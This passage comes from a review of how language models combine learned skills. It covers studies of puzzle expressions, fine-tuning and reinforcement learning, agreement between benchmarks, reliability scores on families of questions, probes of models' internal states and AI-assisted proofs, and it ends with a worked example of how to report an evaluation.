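The models remained unreliable on some shapes of expression. For example, the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8 can make 24 as 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). This expression is "right-heavy" because the complicated part comes after the main operation, so the model has to commit to dividing 8 before it writes the divisor. The table shows what share of each model's four-number expressions with division as the main operation were correct.

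| Shape | 1.5 billion weights | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, two numbers on each side | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Left-heavy, three numbers before the division | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| Right-heavy, three numbers after it | 61% | 76% | 80% |

Park and colleagues call this a "lookahead bottleneck" and consider it fundamental to models that write from left to right. But right-heavy expressions were much harder than left-heavy ones only for the smallest model. When subtraction was the main operation, the largest model did slightly better on right-heavy expressions (86%) than on left-heavy ones (84%). The advantage of balanced expressions is more consistent.

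### Parts that already contain combinations

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can combine facts in its prompt with facts it remembers from training. One question asks for the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor. The prompt names the editor, but the model has to remember from training who the editor's partner is. All the people are invented, so the model can't have learned the answers in pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in two ways and tested each version on questions that require both memory and the prompt.

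| Fine-tuning questions | Familiar sequences of relations | New sequences of familiar relations | Sequences with an unfamiliar relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only and prompt only | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
| Mixed | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |

The middle column is the fair test of composition, and there the score fell only from 90% to 76%. The last column, where it fell to 18%, tests relations that appeared in none of the training questions, so one of the atoms is unfamiliar. Cheng and colleagues nonetheless emphasise the fall to 18% and conclude that fine-tuning on mixed questions leads to memorisation.

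They then used reinforcement learning on 12,800 mixed questions. The model that had learned both separate skills nearly doubled its scores on all three kinds of test. Models that had learned only one of the skills did not generalise well. Models first fine-tuned on a small share of the mixed questions hardly improved. The separate skills therefore mattered, but so did practice at combining them, since the model scored only 28% on new sequences without it.

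Even the "atomic" questions each required the model to link two to five facts, either all from memory or all from the prompt. In He and colleagues' terms, the model had practised chains before reinforcement learning but still had to learn to switch between skills within a chain.

### Whether the first combinations must come from earlier training

*Select and Improve* (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it has only used separately. The problems come from finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements. Each problem is a chain of smaller ones in which each answer feeds into the next. The researchers fine-tuned one model on data that included two-part chains and another on data without chains, then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts. The model fine-tuned on two-part chains improved substantially, while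 the other did not improve at all, although it had the separate skills. The paper describes this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result, because their model learned to combine functions that its fine-tuning had presented only one at a time.

Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, agree that the ability comes from fine-tuning. They had models write short programs and found that a handful of training examples was enough if no shortcut could solve them, while ten times as many examples that shortcuts could solve had no effect. Reinforcement learning preserved the ability but did not extend it to deeper combinations. The shortcut result fits what Pruthi and colleagues found about composition equivalence, since a model doesn't practice combining when a simpler function can replace the combination.

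Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, using a model whose pretraining data they knew completely. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pretrained version had rarely solved even with many more attempts. But it was pretrained on chains of simple symbol replacements, so it too had practised linking steps.

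Yuan and colleagues therefore provide the main evidence that reinforcement learning can build on separately learned skills. They also show that the training did more than make the original model's existing answers more likely. On problems with five functions, the trained model led the original by 4 points with one attempt per problem and by about 25 points with 1,024 attempts.

The two results may be compatible, because the training problems differed in difficulty. Sun and colleagues note that reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds at the start. Yuan and colleagues collected 16 answers to each problem. If a model is right on 5% of its attempts, 56% of these groups of 16 contain at least one right answer. If it is right on 0.1%, fewer than 2% do, and the model learns almost nothing. Problems with two functions may have been easy enough for a model with no practice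 at combining to solve occasionally, while the chains of three to five parts in *Select and Improve* may have been too hard. The two-part examples in fine-tuning could have helped simply by making the first successes possible. No one has tested this explanation directly.

Pretraining may also have mattered. The functions in Yuan and colleagues' experiment were new to Llama, but its pretraining text almost certainly included computer code, where nested calls like f(g(x)) are common. Llama may therefore have learned something about nesting before the experiment began.

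### What the designs have in common

| Study | Were the parts mastered first? | Combinations in training | How depth varied | i.i.d. score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Unevenly | None | Not varied systematically | Often above 69% on separate skills, but 22% on one |
| He and colleagues | Nearly, at Level III | None in one run, only combinations in the other | Lengths 5–10 in training, up to 30 in the test | High on atomic tasks at Level III, even without training |
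| Yuan and colleagues | Yes, about 90% after practice on single functions | None in one run, pairs of other functions in another | One or two functions in training, up to six in the main test | 90% on single functions, with under 25% on pairs |
| Park and colleagues | Not taught separately | Whole puzzles, without one family of shapes | Same length for new shapes, then five and six numbers | 94–98% on four-number puzzles, within 32 attempts |
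| Cheng and colleagues | Yes, in the successful run | Mixed questions during reinforcement learning | Two to five linked facts throughout | 90% after fine-tuning on mixed questions, with 76% on new sequences |
| *Select and Improve* | Yes | Two-part chains in one fine-tuning run, longer chains in all reinforcement learning | Two parts in fine-tuning, three to five afterwards | Both models had the separate skills, but only one improved on chains |

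None of these studies shows that training a model on separate skills reliably teaches it to combine them. Where researchers found strong transfer, they had trained the model on some combinations, and it extended what it learned to other functions, other shapes or greater depth. A developer who wants a model to combine skills should therefore include some simple combinations in training, and should test the combination even if the model scores high on each skill.

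It remains open whether those first combinations must come from supervised training or whether reinforcement learning can discover them. To test this, researchers could pretrain a small model on text that contains no nested functions, then teach it invented functions one at a time until it is right on, say, 99% of new inputs. They would then independently vary the number of two-function examples in fine-tuning (none, a few or many) and the number of functions in each reinforcement learning problem (one, two or four). Every run should include the same total number of function applications, and the researchers should record how often the model solves its training problems before reinforcement learning begins.

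The test combinations should use functions that never appeared together in training, and no composition in training should be equivalent to them. If, without any two-function examples, reinforcement learning works on two-function problems but fails on four-function ones, the difficulty of the starting problems would explain the conflict between *Select and Improve* and Yuan and colleagues. If it also fails on two-function problems that the model sometimes solves, the combinations probably have to come from earlier training, and Llama's pretraining becomes the most likely explanation for Yuan and colleagues' success.

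The model trained only on single functions should also be tested with an instruction to apply one function at a time. If its score then rises close to what its accuracy on single functions predicts, it could already combine the functions and had only learned not to.

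## Reading the score

A score on a compositional test is evidence about one kind of new combination, in one dataset, for one way of training a model. People usually want to infer more from it, such as whether the model would also pass other compositional tests, whether it will succeed every time, or whether it works out its answers from the parts.

### Agreement between benchmarks

If several benchmarks measure the same ability, they should rank models in much the same order. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* reports how far this holds for 18 splits of SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and Spider, of which four are random and the rest are compositional. The researchers compared six kinds of model on every split: two LSTMs and a transformer trained from scratch, the pretrained models T5 and BART, and Neural-BTG, which was designed for compositional tasks. They trained each at least three times with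 different seeds.

To compare two splits, they took every pair of models and checked whether the same model scored higher on both. Kendall's τ summarises the result:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Six models make 15 pairs. If two splits rank 12 pairs in the same order and three in the opposite order, τ is 0.6. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give 0 on average.

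| Splits compared | Average τ | Pairs of models in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| The same split with different seeds | 0.76 | 88% |
| Splits of datasets that people wrote | 0.54 | 77% |
| Same data, different kind of split | 0.38 | 69% |
| Different data, same kind of split | 0.32 | 66% |
| All pairs of different splits | 0.22 | 61% |
| Length splits of different datasets | 0.16 | 58% |

Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits had a τ of 0.7 or more, and five of those ten paired a random split with a compositional one. Model rankings could differ even between splits that tested the same kind of novelty. BART beat the transformer on GeoQuery's length split, 36.1% to 22.0%, but did worse than the transformer on Spider's length split, 7.4% to 17.5%. The ranking on SCAN's "turn left" split also changed when invented strings replaced words, with a τ of less than 0.3 between the original split and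 the altered versions.

The individual scores are more encouraging than the averages, because T5 came first on 13 of the 14 compositional splits. On the other, SCAN's length split, an LSTM beat it by about a point. If T5 came first on two splits and the other five models were ordered at random on each, τ between those splits would average 5/15, or 0.33. The low overall τ is therefore about what we would expect if the benchmarks had the same best model but the rest of their rankings were almost unrelated.

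Some of the disagreement about the weaker models is noise. On SCAN's "jump" split, T5 scored 95.0% and no other model scored above 0.4%, so the order of the other five is meaningless. The researchers looked for such distortions by checking whether τ depended on the models' average accuracy, and found that it didn't. But T5 alone raises the average on the "jump" split to 16%, which hides the near-total failure of the other five models.

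Tests can also agree simply because a better model tends to do better at everything. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) removed this effect. They fine-tuned two families of open models, OPT and OLMo 2, on at most 128 examples from MNLI or from SNLI, a similar dataset. During each run they repeatedly tested the model on the dataset it was learning from and on seven others, including HANS and PAWS.

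For each of the seven test sets, Boglioni and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts a checkpoint's score from its in-domain accuracy, meaning its accuracy on new items from the fine-tuning dataset. If checkpoints with 80% in-domain accuracy usually score 60% on HANS and one scores 65%, its residual is 5 points, the part of its HANS score that in-domain accuracy doesn't explain. The researchers then measured whether checkpoints with high residuals on one test set also had high residuals on another.

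The correlations between test sets followed no general pattern. The same two test sets could correlate positively for one model and negatively for another, and the correlations did not get stronger as the models got larger. The final scores of the two largest models, which both learned from SNLI, show how much the choice of test matters. Guessing would score 50%.

| Test set | OPT, 30 billion weights | OLMo 2, 32 billion weights |
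|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-domain) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

A tester who used only SciTail would prefer OPT by 16 points, and one who used only PAWS would prefer OLMo 2 by 20. This is good evidence against relying on a single OOD test, but weaker evidence that the underlying abilities are unrelated. OPT stayed close to 50% on several test sets, and changes in a score near chance are mostly noise, so the scores could fail to correlate even if the abilities were related. The experiment also covers only natural language inference, and only HANS and PAWS come close to testing new combinations of familiar words.

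Both studies used models that are now old or small, so the exact figures may not hold for models of late 2026. Still, anyone who claims that a model is good at composition in general should test it on at least two unrelated datasets, not just several splits of one, because results on splits that share data agree somewhat more than results on splits that don't.

### Averages and reliability

A model can average 97% on a set of questions and still be unreliable on some of them. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Humanity's First Exam* with questions most people find easy. In one, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a photograph of a neon sign. Google DeepMind's benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family consists of an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic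 (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

The main score is the share of families in which a model answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts, which takes 16 right answers. A more generous score gives credit for success within four attempts. The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single attempt and reached 100% on the generous score, but averaged 85.8% on the main score. Across all 18 models, the main score ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

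The strict score is higher than it would be if errors were scattered at random. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, got 97.8% of single attempts right. If each answer independently had that chance of being right, the model would pass about 70% of the families (0.978¹⁶), but it passed 92.4%. Its errors must therefore cluster in a small number of families. Kelly and colleagues found that the models' errors also cluster by type, with 73% of wrong answers coming from visual perception errors, such as miscounting objects.

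This clustering limits what the result implies for agents. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy could fail most multi-step tasks if its errors compound. If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy per step would fail more than half of tasks with 23 or more steps. But an agent that works only with text would avoid most of the errors in this benchmark, and one that reads many images might do worse than the calculation suggests.

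Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, so the benchmark doesn't give a failure rate for everyday questions either. It also doesn't show that people are more reliable. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models' scores, and a single-attempt figure doesn't measure how often a person would get 16 answers right.

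Humanity's First Exam tests reliability rather than composition. Each original question targets a single ability, and nobody outside the companies that built the models knows which similar questions were in the training data. But its scoring method would improve many compositional tests. Suppose two models both score 90% on new combinations. One always succeeds on nine combinations out of ten and always fails on the tenth, while the other has a 90% chance of success on every item. If items are grouped into families of four that need the same combination, and a model passes a family only by getting all four right, the first model passes 90% of the families and the second about 66%. The developer of the first might only need to add some training examples, whereas the second model's errors could turn up anywhere.

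Goodale and Mascarenhas's test of the meta-learning network shows the same thing in real data. On 24 of their 100 queries, the network's success depended on which colours the invented words stood for. A test with only one version of each query would not have revealed this.

### Right answers and compositional mechanisms

Even perfect reliability would not show how a model gets its answers. Vegner and colleagues warn against confusing systematic behaviour with systematic representations, and compare the problem to one in animal research. In a common task, an animal sees two identical shapes and has to choose another identical pair over a mixed pair. Psychologists took success as evidence that animals can reason about "same" and "different", until others showed that some animals just respond to how much variety a set contains.

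A compositional test has the same weakness if a model can pass it without combining anything, as it can with composition-equivalent sequences of functions. We can then infer little about the model's representations from either success or failure. Vegner and colleagues add that even on a sound test, a system may fail because a later part of it loses structure that an earlier part represented correctly.

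Some researchers therefore look inside the model. An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, propose a measure called homomorphism error. In algebra, a homomorphism is a mapping that preserves operations, so that combining two things and then mapping them gives the same result as mapping them first and then combining. The measure is

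HE = average distance between Φ(e₁ ∘ e₂) and Φ(e₁) ⋆ Φ(e₂)

Here e₁ and e₂ are expressions such as "jump" and "twice", e₁ ∘ e₂ is the combined expression, and Φ gives the network's internal state for an expression at a given layer. The operator ⋆ is a small function that the researchers train to predict the state of the whole from the states of the parts. The error is low when ⋆ predicts well. Smolensky's hand-built grids would have an error of zero, because each sentence's grid is an exact function of its parts.

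An and Du trained four-layer transformers on SCAN-style commands and added up to 15 meaningless words to the training inputs. With more of these noise words, the homomorphism error for modifiers like "twice" rose from about 0.002 to 0.012, and accuracy on longer commands fell from about 47% to 42%. A curve fitted to these results accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.73).

That figure covers a narrow range of accuracy, only about five points. The noise words could also have raised the error and lowered accuracy separately, making the two move together even if neither affected the other. To test for a causal link, An and Du trained more networks with a penalty on homomorphism error. The error fell and accuracy rose, with a p-value of 0.023, which means a difference this large would be unlikely if the penalty had no effect.

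The definition of the combined state is a more serious problem. An and Du define the state for "jump twice" as the average of the network's states for "jump" and "twice". In the experiment with the penalty, the operator receives both states, so it could reach zero error by averaging them, whatever the network had learned about "twice". The measure would be more convincing if it used a state the network computes for the whole phrase. Until someone tries this on larger models, a low homomorphism error is not good evidence of a compositional mechanism.

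In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) studied pretrained models on two-step tasks, such as finding a book's author and then the author's year of birth. They gave each model ten worked examples and a new item. They first measured the compositionality gap, which is how often a model fails the whole task on items where it gets both steps right separately.

| Model | Compositionality gap |
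|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion weights | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion weights | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini, which reasons before answering | 18% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so we can't tell from these figures how large the gap is now. Khandelwal and Pavlick mainly asked how a model gets the right answer when it succeeds. They used the logit lens, a method that converts the internal state at each layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. If the model goes through the intermediate step, the intermediate answer should appear in the middle layers, before the final answer does.

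In the version of Llama 3 with 3 billion weights, the intermediate step appeared for some tasks and not for others. When the model had to give the Spanish for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite appeared first. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name never appeared, even though the answers were right. The step was either clearly present or clearly absent in about 82% of the items. Across tasks, signs of the step accounted for only 22% of the variation in accuracy, so working through it was not much more successful than going directly to the answer. That estimate is very rough, though, because it is based on only 12 tasks.

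The logit lens can miss an intermediate result that the model stores in some other form, but Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar results with a second method and by altering the internal states. More importantly, these tasks don't use combinations known to be new. The pretraining data may have mentioned a film and its director's age together, in which case the model needs no intermediate step. The study shows that right answers don't imply a compositional mechanism, but it doesn't show that the direct route works for combinations absent from the training data. Pruthi and colleagues' direct models scored 0% on new sequences of lookup tables, which suggests that the direct route often fails on such combinations.

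Another approach is to ask the model to write down the rule. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, gave models 16 examples in which a string of four letters determines a grid of 16 cells. Each letter has two possible values and controls four cells of its own. The examples covered every possible string, and the models had to write a program that reproduces all the grids. Since nothing was held out, it doesn't matter which combinations were in the pretraining text.

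Xu and colleagues measured each program by the size of the equivalent lookup table. A program with a separate rule for each letter has a size of 40, and one that lists all 16 cases in full has a size of 320. When each letter controlled one row of the grid, o3-mini's programs averaged 47 and made almost no errors. When each letter controlled four scattered cells, its programs still made almost no errors, but they averaged 318 because they listed the cases individually. GPT-4o wrote short programs for the scattered cells, and they got nearly every grid wrong.

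An ordinary test of outputs would have given o3-mini nearly full marks both times. But the request was for a program that reproduces the examples, and a list of cases does that, so o3-mini may have been able to find the rule even when it didn't write it. The program a model writes also doesn't necessarily describe what the model's network does. The method is best suited to claims about whether a model can identify and state a rule.

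### Proofs of open problems

Kelly and colleagues introduce their easy questions by contrasting them with recent AI successes in mathematics on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow, and the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

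This Lean proof is better evidence of novelty than any benchmark. Nobody had proved the theorem before, so the training data could not have contained a proof or a semantic duplicate of one. The proof combines definitions, known theorems and rules of inference, many of which were presumably familiar to the model. It is therefore a very large new combination, and one such case is enough to refute the claim that systems built on language models can't go beyond the combinations in their training data.

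Individual successes don't show how often language models succeed. To estimate a failure rate, someone would have to choose a sample of problems in advance and count every attempt. Mathematicians and companies choose problems because they are important or because an approach looks promising, and the successes get most of the publicity.

Computer checking also lets a system that is usually wrong succeed. If a system solves a problem on one attempt in 1,000, then 5,000 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of including at least one correct solution, which a program can then pick out. This resembles the generous score in Humanity's First Exam, where even weak models came close to 100%. Repeated attempts with computer checking are why the same generation of models can contribute to a famous proof but still misread a neon sign.

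The credit also belongs to a larger system, of which the model is only one part. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that Alpöge describes guiding the approach until near the end. About 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026). Live Science also reports a dispute over where the method came from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, which OpenAI denies having seen. The dispute affects how much of the novelty we should attribute to the AI, but not whether the proof is correct or new.

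### A worked report

Suppose a company fine-tunes a pretrained model with 8 billion weights to turn office workers' requests into short programs. The company's command language has 12 operations, such as "find", "sort" and "share", and every program uses three different ones in a row. The company wants to know whether the model can handle pairs of operations that never appear next to each other in its training examples.

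The operations form 132 ordered pairs. The tester withholds 12, chosen so that each operation comes first in one withheld pair and second in another. Every test program contains one withheld pair and one familiar pair. For each program, the tester writes a family of four requests that differ in names and wording. The tester repeats this with two other sets of withheld pairs and trains the model five times on each split.

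| What to report | Result | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| i.i.d. score | 98.1% (97.6–98.5% over 15 runs) | The model has learned the ordinary task |
| OOD score | 84% (71–91% over 15 runs) | New pairs cause errors, and how many depends on the split and seed |
| Families with all four requests right | 69% | About three families in ten contain at least one error |
| Kind of novelty | New pairs of familiar operations, at a familiar length | The test doesn't cover longer programs or new structures |
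| Atom divergence | 0.01 | Each operation is about as common in the test as in training |
| Compound divergence | 0.47, against 0.01 for a random split | Half of the pairs in the test programs never occur in training |
| Equivalence check | 200 test programs per split, after removing those that match a training program on most inputs | Reusing the closest training program would give the right output only 12% of the time |
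| Contamination check | The company created the language after the model's pretraining and never published it | Exact copies are very unlikely, but the model has probably seen similar languages |
| Answer mode | Program only, with no written reasoning or tools | With written reasoning, the OOD score is 97% |

The margin of error depends on the number of families. Requests in the same family need the same program, so their results are not independent, and treating all 800 as independent would make the score look more precise than it is. With 200 independent families, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% margin of about 10 points for each run, compared with about 5 points for 800 independent items. Rojas reports that Kelly and colleagues dealt with the same problem by resampling whole families to calculate their margins.

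The strict score shows that the errors cluster. If each answer had an independent 84% chance of being right, only about 50% of families would pass, but 69% did. The tester therefore looks at each withheld pair separately and finds that the model averages 95% on 27 of the 36 pairs and 51% on the other nine. The company can't claim 95% for the 27 good pairs until it confirms that figure on new requests, because the tester picked those pairs by their scores.

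From these results, the company can claim at most that, without written reasoning, the fine-tuned model usually writes correct three-step programs with pairs of familiar operations that were never adjacent in its fine-tuning data. It should add that some pairs fail about half the time. It can't claim that the model will handle longer programs, do equally well in another command language, or combine operations internally the way a programmer would. If the company plans to let the model reason before answering, the 97% is the more relevant score, and the tester should also calculate the strict family score in that mode before anyone relies on it.
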